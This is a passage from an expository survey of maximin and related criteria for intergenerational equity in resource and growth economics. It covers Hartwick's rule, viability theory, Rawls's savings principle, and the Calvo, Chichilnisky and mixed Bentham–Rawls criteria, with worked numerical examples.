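Suppose the planner wants to hold consumption at some level C. Using the resource faster gives more output, and whatever is left after consumption becomes new capital. Mitra and colleagues show that the planner conserves the economy's productive capacity best by gaining as much capital as possible for each unit of resource, which means choosing R to maximize

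(F − C) / R

If R is too low, consumption takes nearly all the output and little remains to invest. If R is too high, diminishing returns set in. Setting the derivative to zero gives

F − C = R × ∂F/∂R

The left side is investment, and the right side is the amount of resource used times its marginal product, which is what firms in a competitive market would pay for it. So the planner invests all the rent from the resource and consumes the rest of output. This is Hartwick's rule, which John Hartwick published in 1977.

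With output KᵃRᵇ, the rent is always a share b of output. The society invests that share and consumes the other 1 − b. If consumption is constant, then output is constant too, at C/(1 − b), and capital grows by the same amount every year. To keep output level while capital grows, resource use has to be

R = [C/(1 − b)]^(1/b) × K^(−a/b)

To find out which levels of C can last, the planner adds up all the resource that the economy will need as capital grows from K₀ without limit. Each new unit of capital takes R/(bF) units of resource, and the total comes to

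[C/(1 − b)]^((1−b)/b) × K₀^(−(a−b)/b) / (a − b)

The best sustainable plan uses exactly the whole deposit M₀. Setting the total equal to M₀ and solving for C gives Solow's formula for the maximin value:

C = (1 − b) × [(a − b)M₀]^(b/(1−b)) × K₀^((a−b)/(1−b))

With a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and a deposit of 100, a society that starts with 1 unit of capital can consume about 1.26 a year forever. This is how it does so:

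| Year | Capital | Resource used per year | Deposit left | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 27.9 | 100 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 17.4 | 1.26 |
| 50 | 8.0 | 0.06 | 1.6 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 14.9 | 0.008 | 0.4 | 1.26 |

A society that starts with 100 units of capital can sustain 3.49, about 2.8 times as much. Multiplying the deposit by 100 instead would raise sustainable consumption by only two thirds. The table also shows how much the model assumes about technology. By year 100, fifteen times the capital has to make up for using less than a three-thousandth as much of the resource, and this substitution has to continue forever. The Cobb–Douglas form sets no physical minimum on the amount of the resource that production needs.

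If a is not greater than b, the total resource requirement is infinite for any positive C, because resource use falls too slowly as capital grows. If a and b are both 0.2, with the same starting stocks of 1 and 100, a society following Hartwick's rule can consume 1.5 for about 11 years, or 1 for about 14,400 years, before the deposit runs out. The maximin value is zero, so every plan has the same worst case across generations, and a maximin planner is indifferent between emptying the deposit in a decade and making it last ten thousand years.

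### What Hartwick's rule does and does not show

It is tempting to turn the rule into a test: if a country invests all its resource rents, it must be living within its means. But a society in Solow's economy can follow the rule at many different levels of consumption, at least for a while. With the stocks from the table, three of those levels work out as follows:

| Constant consumption | Resource needed to continue forever | Result with a deposit of 100 |
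|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 12.9 | Lasts forever and leaves most of the deposit unused |
| 1.26 | 100 | Lasts forever and uses the whole deposit |
| 1.36 | 199 | Empties the deposit in less than three years |

In each case the society invests exactly its rents, valued at the prices on its own path. After one year, an accountant examining the society that consumes 1.36 would find steady consumption, zero net investment and no sign of trouble.

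The mistake is in the prices. That society initially uses 60 units of resource a year. The marginal product of a unit is about 0.0025, so the rents are 0.15, all of which it invests. But Solow's formula implies that one more unit of resource would raise the maximin value as much as 0.005 more units of capital would. At that price, the society uses up resource worth 0.30 units of capital a year and replaces half of that value.

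Economists call the amount that one more unit of an asset adds to the maximin value its maximin shadow value. If μᵢ is the shadow value of asset i, the maximin value changes over time at the rate

dm/dt = Σ μᵢ × dXᵢ/dt

On a regular maximin path this sum is zero, which is the general form of Hartwick's rule. On any other path, its sign shows whether the society is raising or lowering the level of welfare it can sustain. Cairns and Martinet therefore recommend it as a sustainability indicator even for countries that do not aim to follow maximin.

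Genuine savings, the indicator in common use, also adds up changes in produced and natural capital, but it usually values them at market prices or at prices from a discounted-utilitarian plan. Geir Asheim showed in 1994 that this figure can be positive while consumption exceeds what the economy can sustain. Counting more kinds of natural capital wouldn't fix this, because the prices would still be wrong.

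Consuming less than the maximin value isn't a sufficient test either. If the society in the table consumed only 1.10, less than it could have sustained forever, but invested nothing, it would use 2.6 units of resource a year and empty the deposit in 39 years. This may matter for real countries. Cairns and colleagues cite an estimate that consumption in the United States in 2000 was below the sustainable level, but the estimate doesn't show whether Americans were investing the difference in the right things.

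The right prices are hard to find because calculating what a forest or an oil field adds to the maximin value requires solving the maximin problem for the whole economy. Economists have solved it for only a handful of small models. Cairns and colleagues say the problem cannot yet be solved for any actual economy, and they doubt that governments unable to agree on a carbon price would adopt such prices anyway. They still reject market prices as a substitute, because markets almost certainly do not maximize the sustainable level of utility.

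### Two assets, and how well one replaces the other

In Solow's economy, capital replaces the resource in production. Cairns, Del Campo and Martinet study how one good can replace another in consumption. Their economy has two assets that can both grow, such as a fishery and a stock of machines, or two fisheries. Each asset produces its own good, with diminishing returns, and people get utility from both goods.

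Keeping both stocks constant always sustains some level of utility, and the ecological economist Herman Daly recommended such a steady state in the 1970s. The maximin planner can usually sustain a higher level. If one more unit of the first asset would yield more than one more unit of the second, people should consume less of the first good and more of the second. The first stock then grows and the second shrinks, while utility stays constant. The process ends when the two marginal products are equal.

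Cairns, Del Campo and Martinet (2017), in an earlier version of the paper, give an example simple enough to work through with numbers. Suppose the sea can hold 100 units of fish but now holds 10, and a stock of X units grows by 0.2 × X × (1 − X/100) a year. People also own 100 units of capital that earn 5 percent, and they don't mind whether they consume fish or the other good.

If they keep both stocks constant, they get 6.8 a year, 1.8 from the fish and 5 from the capital. The maximin plan gives them 8.1 a year. They stop fishing for a little over eight years and live off their capital, which falls from 100 to 68 while the fish recover to 37.5. From then on the fish yield 4.7 a year and the capital 3.4, and both stocks stay constant. The recovery stops at 37.5 because an extra fish left in the sea then earns 5 percent, the same as capital.

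In the two-asset economy, a discounted-utilitarian planner would move toward stocks whose marginal products equal the utility discount rate, whatever stocks it inherited. A maximin planner instead stops at the first point where the two marginal products equal each other, so its final stocks depend on its initial ones, and a poor society remains poor.

The gain from 6.8 to 8.1 depends on people's willingness to go without fish. If both goods are essential but people can partly make up for less of one with more of the other, they fish less during the recovery but never stop completely. At the other extreme, suppose people need the two goods in equal amounts, so that utility is whichever amount is smaller. They can sustain only 1.8, which is what the fish provide. They can't let the fish recover, because any cut in the catch would immediately lower utility below 1.8. They need only 36 units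 of capital to match the catch, so the other 64 add nothing to the maximin value.

These cases correspond to an old dispute in environmental economics. Supporters of "weak sustainability" think that other kinds of capital can replace natural assets, while supporters of "strong sustainability" think that some natural assets have no substitute. Moritz Drupp surveyed the empirical estimates in 2018 and found that most studies report fairly high substitutability between ecosystem services and manufactured goods. But as Cairns and colleagues point out, substitutability may fall as nature becomes scarcer, so estimates from times of relative plenty may be a poor guide to the scarcity that worries people most.

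Very easy substitution creates a small technical difficulty, because there may be no maximin plan. Mitra and colleagues consider an economy whose output is K + R, with a capital stock of 1 and a resource deposit of 1. The society can sustain any consumption below 2 by quickly turning the resource into capital, but it can't sustain 2 itself because the conversion takes some time. For every plan there is therefore a slightly better one, so no plan is maximin.

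### When maximin leaves the plan undetermined

Sometimes a generation can have more than the minimum level of welfare, and giving up its surplus wouldn't help the worst-off generation or any other. Economists call these cases non-regular, and they occur even in very simple models.

In the toy economy, a society that starts with a stock of 9 can give generation 0 anything from 4 to 8 and still give every later generation 4. All these plans have the same minimum, so a maximin planner is indifferent between them. At stocks above 4, an extra unit of capital has a shadow value of zero.

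Cairns and Martinet give a similar example with a fishery. A full sea holds a stock of 1, and the largest sustainable catch is 0.25 a year, at a stock of 0.5. Starting from a full sea, people fish hard, catching 0.9 a year at first and 0.45 by the time the stock has halved. The maximin value stays at 0.25 throughout, so their fishing up to that point is consistent with maximin. If they keep up the same effort, the stock falls towards 0.1 and the sustainable catch towards 0.09.

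Redundant stocks of this kind are less common in the two-asset economy. If people can replace one good with the other, they can use a surplus of one by consuming it while they build up the scarce one. Cairns and colleagues find that redundancy then arises only if the output of both technologies peaks and then falls as the stock grows, and only if the society already owns enough to sustain the highest possible level of welfare.

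In another kind of non-regular case, the present generation is the worst off and no plan can improve its welfare. Suppose that a small workforce limits generation 0 to a utility of 1, however rich its forests are, and that one plan gives every later generation a utility of 2 while another gives them 3. The minimum is 1 under both plans, so maximin ranks them as equal.

Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, is the usual way to break such ties. It compares the worst-off generations under two plans. If they are equally well off, it compares the next worst-off, and so on until the plans differ. In the workforce example, it picks the plan that gives later generations 3.

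With infinitely many generations there may be no end to the ties, since infinitely many people can share the lowest level. But if two plans differ for only finitely many generations, the planner can leave everyone else out of the comparison. Here are three plans for the society with a stock of 9:

| Plan | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Everyone later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take more than 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
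| Use the surplus at once | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Share the surplus | 6 | 5.80 | 4 |

Maximin ranks all three as equal. Leximin ranks sharing the surplus first, because the worse-off of generations 0 and 1 then gets 5.80 instead of 4. It ranks using the surplus at once second, above never taking more than 4, because generation 0 gains and nobody loses. Unlike maximin, leximin therefore respects strong Pareto in comparisons like these, while still giving the worst-off absolute priority.

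Leximin doesn't select a single plan here, because some generation has more than its successor however the society shares out the surplus. Moving a little from that generation to its successor gives a plan that leximin ranks higher. This problem doesn't arise on a regular path, because only one stream achieves the highest minimum.

### Finding the highest floor

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics, offers another way to find the maximin value. The planner fixes a floor, such as consumption of at least 3, instead of looking for the best plan, and asks from which states a society can stay at or above that floor forever. These states form the viability kernel. Martinet (2007), in *Maximizing minimal rights for sustainability*, explains that a society inside the kernel always has at least one decision that keeps it there, while a society outside it will fall below the floor in finite time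 whatever it decides.

In the toy economy, the kernel for a floor of 3 contains every stock of 1 or more. A society with a stock of 0.9 can give generations 0, 1 and 2 their 3 units each, but generation 3 then has only 0.38 to divide between consumption and investment.

The same thing can happen with natural systems. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) maps the kernel for a lake and a neighbouring farm, and shows states from which even the most severe controls can't keep the system within its limits. The edge of the kernel is especially useful for managers to know about, because only some decisions are safe there and they have to choose one of those. Well inside the kernel, any permitted decision is safe for the moment.

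A society's maximin value is the highest floor whose kernel still contains its present stock. In the toy economy, raising the floor to 3.66 shrinks the kernel to stocks of 2 or more, and raising it to 4 shrinks the kernel to stocks of 4 or more. Above 4, the kernel is empty. Doyen and Martinet (2012), in *Maximin, viability and sustainability*, prove that this link between maximin and the kernel holds more generally. In Solow's economy, the highest floor for consumption is the level given by Solow's formula.

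The method also works with more than one floor. Martinet lets the planner guarantee that part of the resource will stay in the ground forever, as well as guaranteeing a level of consumption. The formula stays the same, except that only the remaining part of the deposit counts. For the society with 1 unit of capital and a deposit of 100, the options include these:

| Resource preserved forever | Highest consumption that can last |
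|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 |
| 50 | 1.16 |
| 90 | 0.97 |

Preserving half the deposit lowers every generation's consumption by about 7 percent. Maximin alone doesn't determine which of these rows to choose unless utility also depends on the resource itself, so Martinet has the planner choose according to how much people value each guarantee. Gajardo and Doyen provide algorithms for approximating such trade-offs in models of renewable resources, and *On the set of robust sustainable thresholds for uncertain control systems* (2021) is about finding floors that hold in every scenario in a given set.

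A planner can also deliberately set the floor below the maximin value. Many more paths then stay above the floor, including some on which generation 0 invests in growth.

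## Why maximin can keep a poor society poor

Setting the floor below the maximin value means giving up maximin. As in the toy economy, a maximin planner won't let the poorest generation save for better-off successors. If generation 0 is the poorest, it invests only enough to replace worn-out capital.

An economy slightly more realistic than the toy one shows how much growth this can rule out. Suppose people produce √k from a capital stock of k, and 5 percent of the stock wears out each period. If they replace what wears out, they can consume

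c = √k − 0.05k

With a stock of 4, a society produces 2, spends 0.2 on replacement and consumes 1.8. Sustainable consumption is highest at a stock of 100, where the society produces 10, spends 5 on replacement and consumes 5. A maximin planner who inherits a stock of 4 holds consumption at 1.8 forever.

Leaving this state would require only a small sacrifice. If people in period 0 consumed 1.7, they would pass on a stock of 4.1, and consumption could be about 0.02 higher in every later period. Within six periods, the total gain would exceed the initial loss. If people consumed 1.6 for ten periods in a row, the stock would reach 8.6 and everyone afterwards could consume 2.5. The planner rejects both plans because some people would consume less than 1.8.

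The same result holds for production functions other than the square root. *Saving and dissaving under Ramsey-Rawls criterion* (Ha-Huy and Nguyen, 2019) proves that if returns to capital never increase and the society starts below the golden-rule stock, the only maximin plan is to keep the stock where it is. This holds even in economies productive enough to grow without limit. Leximin selects the same plan, because it only breaks ties between maximin plans and here there is only one.

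Robert Solow named two difficulties when he applied maximin to growth in 1974. First, maximin perpetuates initial poverty. It is an attractive objective for a society that already has enough capital for a decent life, but it gives no reason to accumulate that capital in the first place. Second, a maximin planner makes odd choices when technology keeps improving.

Suppose that in the example, better technology raises the output from any given stock by 1 percent each period. If people maintain their stock of 4, consumption rises from 1.8 in period 0 to 5.2 in period 100. The people in period 0 are then the poorest, and the planner can help them by letting them consume some of the capital, because later technology will make up for it. The maximin plan keeps consumption at about 1.89 in every period, and the stock falls to about 0.5 by period 100. Compared with maintaining the stock, this plan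 raises consumption by 0.09 in period 0 and lowers it by 3.3 in period 100.

The economist Y. Hossein Farzin criticizes maximin as a "poverty equalizer" in poor countries, where all generations would share the same low level of welfare.

Maximin is harder to abandon than these examples suggest, though. Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden showed in 2010 that a planner must accept maximin if two conditions hold. The first is that the planner never imposes a large sacrifice on the worst-off for the sake of tiny gains to better-off people, however many of them there are. The second is that copying the whole population doesn't change the planner's ranking. So anyone who wants period 0 to give up 0.1 must either drop the second condition or accept that tiny gains to enough people can sometimes justify a much larger sacrifice.

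### Impatience and increasing returns

A planner can also stay at 1.8 out of impatience. Under discounted utilitarianism, the planner adjusts the stock until the net return on one more unit of capital equals the utility discount rate:

1/(2√k) − 0.05 = δ

At a stock of 4, the return is 20 percent. The stock that the planner eventually reaches depends on δ as follows:

| Utility discount rate per period | Final stock | Final consumption |
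|---|---|---|
| 3% | 39.1 | 4.30 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 2.78 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.80 |
| 45% | 1 | 0.95 |

A planner who discounts at 20 percent and inherits a stock of 4 consumes 1.8 forever, just as the maximin planner does. A more impatient planner makes the society even poorer. We can't tell from stagnation alone whether a planner refuses to burden the poorest generation or just cares little about later ones.

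The two planners would respond differently to a gift of capital. If foreigners raised the stock from 4 to 20, the maximin planner would keep it there and people would consume 3.5 forever. The impatient planner would run it back down to 4.

In this economy capital is most productive where it is scarcest, which makes escape from poverty cheap. Some investments work the other way round, because they yield nothing until they are complete. Suppose a society with an income of 1.8 can build a port that costs 8 and then raises income by 2 in every period. People need 1.0 to live on, so they can put 0.8 a period into construction, and the port takes ten periods to build. Let utility equal consumption. With n periods of work left, a discounting planner finishes the port if

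2βⁿ > 0.8(1 − βⁿ)

The left side is proportional to the discounted gains after completion, and the right side to the discounted losses before it. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the condition holds only if n is 6 or less, so the planner completes a port that is four-tenths built but never starts one from nothing. At 3 percent, the planner would start a port that took 42 periods.

A. K. Skiba analysed the general case in 1978, in which returns first increase and then diminish. There can be a threshold stock above which a discounting planner builds the economy up and below which the same planner lets it run down. Two societies with the same technology and patience can then end up one rich and the other poor because they started on opposite sides of the threshold.

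A maximin planner would not finish the port even with one period of work left, because the people of that period would get 1.0 instead of 1.8. In some societies, no planner could finish it, whatever its objective. If people need 1.6 to live on and unfinished works lose 5 percent of their value each period, construction can never get past 4 of the 8 units.

### Rawls's savings principle

Rawls thought that early generations owe something to later ones, so he wanted to avoid a rule under which nobody saves, but his theory made that difficult. He derives principles of justice from an imagined agreement, the original position, between people who don't know their own place in society. These people all belong to the same generation, but they don't know which one.

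Not knowing which generation they belong to is not enough to make the parties save. As Brandstedt (2016) explains in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the parties decide can change that. Later generations can do nothing for the parties in return. If the parties care only about themselves, they do best by saving nothing, whichever generation they turn out to be.

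Rawls therefore added a separate principle of just savings, which Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, describes as having two stages. In the first, each generation saves a share of its output, which is low while people are poor and rises as they get richer. In the second, which begins once just institutions are firmly established, justice requires only that people preserve those institutions and the capital that supports them. They may go on saving for other reasons, but they don't owe their descendants a higher standard of living.

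Suppose just institutions in the √k economy require consumption of 3.0. Society then has to build its stock up from 4 to 13.5. After that, the duty to accumulate ends, even though consumption of 5.0 is attainable. Rawls accepted this because he didn't think a just society needed to be rich.

He never specified savings rates, but he reasonably hoped to avoid very high ones. In *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen cites a model by Kenneth Arrow in which the optimal plan sets aside at least two thirds of output for future people. Arrow considered this an unacceptable strain on the present generation.

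It is less clear why people in the original position would agree to save at all. In 1971 Rawls had them represent family lines and care about their descendants. The philosopher Jane English objected that this builds the answer into the premises. Rawls later asked the parties to choose the savings schedule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. That works well for anyone with predecessors who saved, but the parties might belong to the first generation that does. Picchio illustrates the problem with these levels of income and wealth:

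| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two-stage saving | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

If the parties apply the worst-case rule to their uncertainty about which generation they are in, they choose not to save, and the society stagnates again. Picchio argues that the rule is reasonable only when there is little to gain from taking a chance and the worst outcome is hard to accept. Here the gain is large and the first generation's burden is modest. He proposes that the parties instead choose the option with the best possible outcome.

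Under that rule, the size of generation 1's loss doesn't matter, so only the proviso that no outcome may be intolerable protects early generations. The rule also gives the parties no reason to stop at 5 if a later generation could have 6. Picchio accepts this and argues for a principle that requires continual growth, which Rawls had wanted to avoid.

Brandstedt looks for a motive in what people already value. Many of their projects would lose much of their point if nobody continued them, so the parties have a reason to preserve the conditions for continuing them, even if they feel nothing for their descendants. This explains why they would leave something behind, but not how much.

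The philosopher Steven Wall thinks that if justice can require a poor generation to save for richer ones, the underlying idea must be that benefits to the worse-off matter more, without always outweighing larger benefits to others. If he is right, Rawls's savings principle fits better with a criterion that gives the worst-off generation extra weight than with maximin. Picchio disagrees, and thinks that Rawls's concern for the least advantaged rests on reciprocity instead.

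### Parents who care about their children

Kenneth Arrow and Partha Dasgupta took up the idea of family ties in 1973 and 1974. They kept maximin but changed what it applies to. In the simplest version, each generation's welfare is its own utility plus a fraction b of its children's:

Vₜ = u(cₜ) + b × u(cₜ₊₁)

The planner maximizes the lowest V. In the √k economy, let utility equal consumption and let b be 0.9. If everyone consumes 1.8, each generation's V is 3.42. Now suppose people in period 0 consume only 1.70 and their children consume all the proceeds of that saving, which gives the children 1.92 and returns the stock to 4. Each later pair of generations does the same. The generations that save have a V of 3.43 and those that receive have 3.45, so the lowest V has risen from 3.42 to 3.43.

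Maximin now allows saving, but the society doesn't grow. Consumption alternates between 1.70 and 1.92 forever, and the stock returns to 4 every second period. Arrow doubted that this sawtooth pattern matched anyone's idea of justice. If b is below about 0.83, maximin rules out even this much saving, because parents value their children's gain less than their own loss.

Edmund Phelps and John Riley found another motive for saving in 1978, in a model where generations overlap. People who save when young are still alive when the investment pays off, so the next generation can compensate them in old age. According to the HET Website, saving therefore need not be zero, even under maximin.

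Guillermo Calvo extended parental concern to all later generations. Each generation's welfare is the discounted sum of utilities from its own date onwards, and the Calvo criterion ranks streams by the lowest of these sums:

W = min over t of (uₜ + βuₜ₊₁ + β²uₜ₊₂ + …)

Suppose parents in the √k economy discount at 3 percent. Starting from a stock of 4, the discounted-utilitarian plan leaves each generation with more capital than the one before, so period 0 has the lowest discounted sum. That plan already makes period 0's sum as large as possible, so the Calvo planner follows it too, and consumption rises towards 4.30.

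A society that starts with a stock of 64 can sustain 4.8. A discounted-utilitarian planner would let that level fall to 4.30, leaving later generations with lower sums than the first. The Calvo planner maintains the stock instead. Calvo's criterion therefore allows a poor society to grow and prevents a rich one from declining.

However, the Calvo planner also leaves the society at 1.8 if parents care too little about their descendants, discounting at 20 percent or more. The criterion treats people's concern for their descendants as part of their own welfare, so a hungry generation can count as well off because its grandchildren will be rich. And when people care about later generations, those generations may want to change the plan.

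The form of altruism matters as much as its strength. HET Website considers a father who divides a cake with his son, undervalues the son's utility by 20 percent, and maximises the smaller of the two resulting figures. He gives his son 56 percent of the cake, because the son appears harder to satisfy. If he applies the same discount for each further generation, the most distant descendants always appear worst off, and he consumes nothing. Discounting makes a planner who adds up utilities favour the present, but it makes this father favour his descendants.

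### Adding a discounted sum

A planner can also keep ordinary utilities and add a discounted sum to the maximin objective. Ha-Huy and Nguyen study this version of the mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion:

W = Σ βᵗu(cₜ) + a × inf over t of u(cₜ)

Here a is the extra weight the planner puts on the worst-off generation. If the society starts with less capital than a discounted-utilitarian planner would eventually choose, the planner builds up capital, however large a is. The planner first holds consumption constant at a level slightly below the maximin value. Once enough capital has built up, consumption rises along the path that a discounted-utilitarian planner would choose from that stock.

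No weight on the worst-off is heavy enough to prevent this, because growth compounds. In the √k economy, extra capital initially earns 20 percent a period, so making the sacrifice a thousand times smaller delays growth by only about 38 periods. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that delay reduces the present value of the growth by about two thirds. The benefit therefore shrinks much more slowly than the sacrifice, and a small enough sacrifice is always worth making.

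Like the Calvo criterion, the mixed criterion lifts this society out of poverty only if the utility discount rate is below the return on capital. If the discount rate is above 20 percent, a planner using only the discounted sum would run the stock down from 4. A large enough value of a prevents this decline but doesn't produce growth, and a smaller value lets the stock fall part of the way.

### Growth below the maximin value

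Cairns and Martinet (2019), in *Growth and Long-Run Sustainability*, respond differently to the objection that maximin leads to stagnation. They treat the maximin value as a limit on a society's consumption, not as the objective. A society that consumes less than this limit can invest the difference, which raises the maximin value and lets consumption grow. Once consumption reaches the maximin value, growth has to stop.

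Their first example is a fishery in which overfishing has reduced the stock to a tenth of its natural level. People can catch 0.09 per unit of time forever. If they instead reduce their fishing effort from 0.9 to 0.5, the catch falls to 0.05 at first, then rises towards 0.25, the maximum sustainable catch. A smaller cut, to 0.7, lowers the catch to 0.07 at first and eventually yields 0.21. If the species grows by 20 percent a year when scarce, the catch returns to 0.09 after about eight years with the larger cut and about seven with the smaller one.

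The second example is Solow's economy with an exhaustible resource. It starts with a capital stock of 10 and a deposit of 100, and the exponents on capital and the resource are 2/3 and 1/3. The society can follow the maximin plan or one of these growth paths:

| Initial consumption | Growth rate | Growth stops after | Consumption from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.17 (maximin) | 0% | — | 12.17 |
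| 10.95 | 5% | about 4 years | 13.35 |
| 8.52 | 10% | about 8 years | 18.25 |

On the last path, people first give up 30 percent of what they could have sustained, and within four years they consume more than the original maximin value. If a society on the 5 percent path doesn't stop in time and lets consumption grow past the maximin value, it uses up what it needs to sustain itself and eventually collapses. Cairns and Martinet also assume that the society invests what it gives up as effectively as possible, since consuming less alone is not enough.

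Their argument shows that a sustainable society need not be a stagnant one. But maximin still rules out every growth path, because on each one somebody gets less than the original maximin value. They chose their growth paths as illustrations, and a planner would need some other criterion to decide whether the first generation should give up 10 percent, 30 percent or nothing.

### Rich and poor countries

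All these models have one representative person per generation, so the poorest generation is the one with the lowest consumption. In practice, rich and poor people live at the same time. Cairns, Del Campo and Martinet (2021), in *Intragenerational Inequality Aversion and Intergenerational Equity*, study two countries that have the same technology but different amounts of capital. They first assume that neither country can transfer anything to the other.

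Suppose both countries have the √k technology, and the rich one has a stock of 36 and the poor one a stock of 4. If the planner applies maximin to each country separately, the rich country will always consume 4.2 and the poor one 1.8. Generations within each country are equal, but the gap between the countries never closes.

If the planner instead maximizes the lowest total consumption of any generation, the poor country grows. Capital earns 20 percent in the poor country and about 3 percent in the rich one, so the planner invests in the poor country. For almost six years, people in the poor country consume nothing and invest all their output, while people in the rich country consume 6.8 a year and run down their capital. Each country then has a capital stock of about 19 and consumes 3.4 a year. Total consumption is 6.8 a year throughout, compared with 6.0 if neither country had changed.

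Starving the poor country for six years is an unattractive way to end its poverty, so Cairns and colleagues add an aversion to inequality within each generation. The poor country then consumes part of its output from the start, and its consumption rises as the rich country's falls. It catches up more slowly, and every generation can have only a lower level of welfare. Total consumption falls over time, because early generations are more unequal and need a larger total to make up for it.

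If the countries have different technologies and capital earns a higher return in the rich country, the planner builds up capital there and runs down the poor country's stock. With no aversion to inequality, the planner may even use up that stock entirely.

Even when the countries share a technology, the trap returns if aversion to inequality within a generation is infinite, which makes each generation's welfare equal to that of its poorer country. Consumption in the rich country then cannot make up for any sacrifice in the poor one, so the poor country saves nothing and stays at 1.8 unless the rich country transfers some of its capital or consumption.

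## Criteria that combine growth with protection of the future

In the √k economy, a discounted-utilitarian planner builds up a poor society's capital but runs down a rich society's, while a maximin planner does neither. Several economists have looked for a criterion that allows the poor society to grow without allowing the rich one to decline. The Calvo criterion does this in the √k economy, but it counts parents' concern for their descendants as part of the parents' own welfare. Four other criteria use only each generation's own utility.

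Three utility streams illustrate the problem:

X = 1, 1, 1, 1, …

Y = 0.5, 2, 2, 2, …

Z = 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …

In X, every generation has a utility of 1. In Y, generation 0 has 0.5 and every later generation has 2. In Z, generation 0 lives well and every later generation has 0.5. People who favour growth but object to living at the future's expense would presumably rank Y first and Z last. With a discount factor of 0.5, discounted utilitarianism ranks Z first, because it gives generation 0 as much weight as all later generations together. Maximin ranks X first and treats Y and Z as equal, although only one generation has 0.5 in Y and infinitely many do in Z.

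### The Chichilnisky criterion

Graciela Chichilnisky's criterion adds the long-run limit of utility to the discounted sum:

W = (1 − γ) × (1 − β)Σβᵗuₜ + γ × lim uₜ

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the sum by 1 − β normalises it, so that a constant utility of 1 scores 1 on both parts. If utility never settles, the lim inf, which is the lowest level to which utility keeps returning, often replaces the limit.

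The discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present, and the limit, like the long-run average, is a dictatorship of the future. Chichilnisky wanted a complete ranking that is neither of these and that counts any gain to any generation as an improvement. Adding the discounted sum to the limit gives such a ranking. She also proved that, if the ranking is continuous and satisfies an independence condition, it must be a sum of this kind. The discount rate in the first part may vary over time.

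Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1993), in *Sustainable Growth and the Green Golden Rule*, use a calculation to motivate protecting the future. They write that at a discount rate of 5 percent, the world's annual output is worth no more than a good apartment if it arrives 200 years from now. Their arithmetic is wrong. World output was about 25 trillion dollars when they wrote, so the answer is over a billion dollars, which is still a strangely low value for a year of the world's output.

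A planner who cared only about the long-run limit of utility would aim for the golden-rule stock of capital if utility depended on consumption alone. If people also valued the environment for its own sake, the planner would aim for what Beltratti and colleagues call the green golden rule, the highest utility that people can maintain forever from both consumption and the environment.

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, give a numerical example of a resource of this kind, such as a forest. The forest can hold 12,000 units of wood, and a stock of x grows by 0.04 × x × (1 − x/12,000) per period. People get utility ln c + ln x from a harvest of c and a standing forest of x. The largest sustainable harvest is 120, from a stock of 6,000. The green golden rule is a stock of 8,000 with a harvest of 107, because people prefer the extra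 forest to the last 13 units of wood. A discounted-utilitarian planner with a discount rate of 5 percent ends up with a stock of 3,000 and a harvest of 90, which is less forest and less wood than in either of the other two cases.

A planner who maximizes the limit has no reason to keep a poor society poor, since low utility at the start doesn't lower the limit. But when the planner also cares about the discounted sum, there is often no best plan. Suppose that a society in the √k economy has a stock of 39.1, which is where a planner who discounts at 3 percent would want to stay, and that utility equals consumption. People can consume 4.30 forever. The golden-rule stock of 100 would support 5.00, and they could reach it by consuming 3.30 for about 42 periods. The cost depends on when they start:

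| Build-up begins | Loss in the normalised discounted sum | Long-run consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.51 | 5.00 |
| In 100 periods | 0.03 | 5.00 |
| In 200 periods | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| Never | 0 | 4.30 |

Delaying the build-up makes the sacrifice it requires count for less and doesn't reduce the long-run benefit, so the planner always does better by starting later. But a planner who never starts never gets the benefit, and however small γ is, starting late enough is better than never starting.

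This is partly because changing the plan for a finite number of periods does not change the limit, as Beltratti and colleagues pointed out. Over any such stretch, a best plan would therefore have to satisfy the same conditions as a discounted-utilitarian one, and the limit never gives the planner a reason to act at a particular date. The standard one-sector economy has no best plan, although Beltratti and colleagues expected mild conditions to guarantee one.

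The conflict disappears when discounting alone leads to the highest possible limit. In the constant-returns model, this happens when the return on capital is above the discount rate, because consumption then grows without bound. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long also mention a simple model of a non-renewable resource in which a best plan exists. In Chichilnisky's model of a renewable resource, the best plans imply a discount rate that falls towards zero, so the discounted part eventually no longer leads away from the green golden rule.

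Another way to get a definite plan is to let each generation choose for itself, knowing that later generations will do the same. Asheim and Ekeland (2016), in *Resource conservation across generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky model*, study this game in a one-sector economy. In the outcome they find most plausible, a poor society follows the discounted-utilitarian path, so γ makes no difference. A society with somewhat more capital preserves it, and a very rich society runs its capital down. In the √k economy, with a discount rate of 3 percent and equal weights, their formula implies that society would preserve any stock between 39 and about 59.

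### The mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long proposed the mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion to fix a problem with Chichilnisky's criterion. They replaced Chichilnisky's limit with the utility of the worst-off generation, giving it a weight of θ and the discounted sum a weight of 1 − θ. Because the minimum covers every generation, including the present one, the planner can't put off caring about it. A best plan exists in the models they examine.

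Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long motivate their criterion with Rawls's original position, in which the parties represent family lines. A family line is in one sense a single individual, and people don't usually object when an individual discounts their own later consumption. But it also consists of many people, and the worst-off among them have a special claim. They therefore think each party would care about both the discounted sum and the minimum, and would accept some trade-off between them. They call maximin a "dictatorship of the least advantaged" and read Rawls's refusal to apply it to saving as a rejection of that dictatorship.

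As Ha-Huy and Nguyen found, a planner with this criterion lets a poor society grow if capital earns more than the discount rate. What happens to a rich society is less familiar. The planner lets its stock fall for a while and then stops the decline at a level that depends on where the society started. These are the results for the forest:

| Starting stock | Weight on the worst-off (θ) | Final stock | Final harvest |
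|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.5 | 3,000 | 90 |
| 9,000 | 0.5 | 5,070 | 117 |
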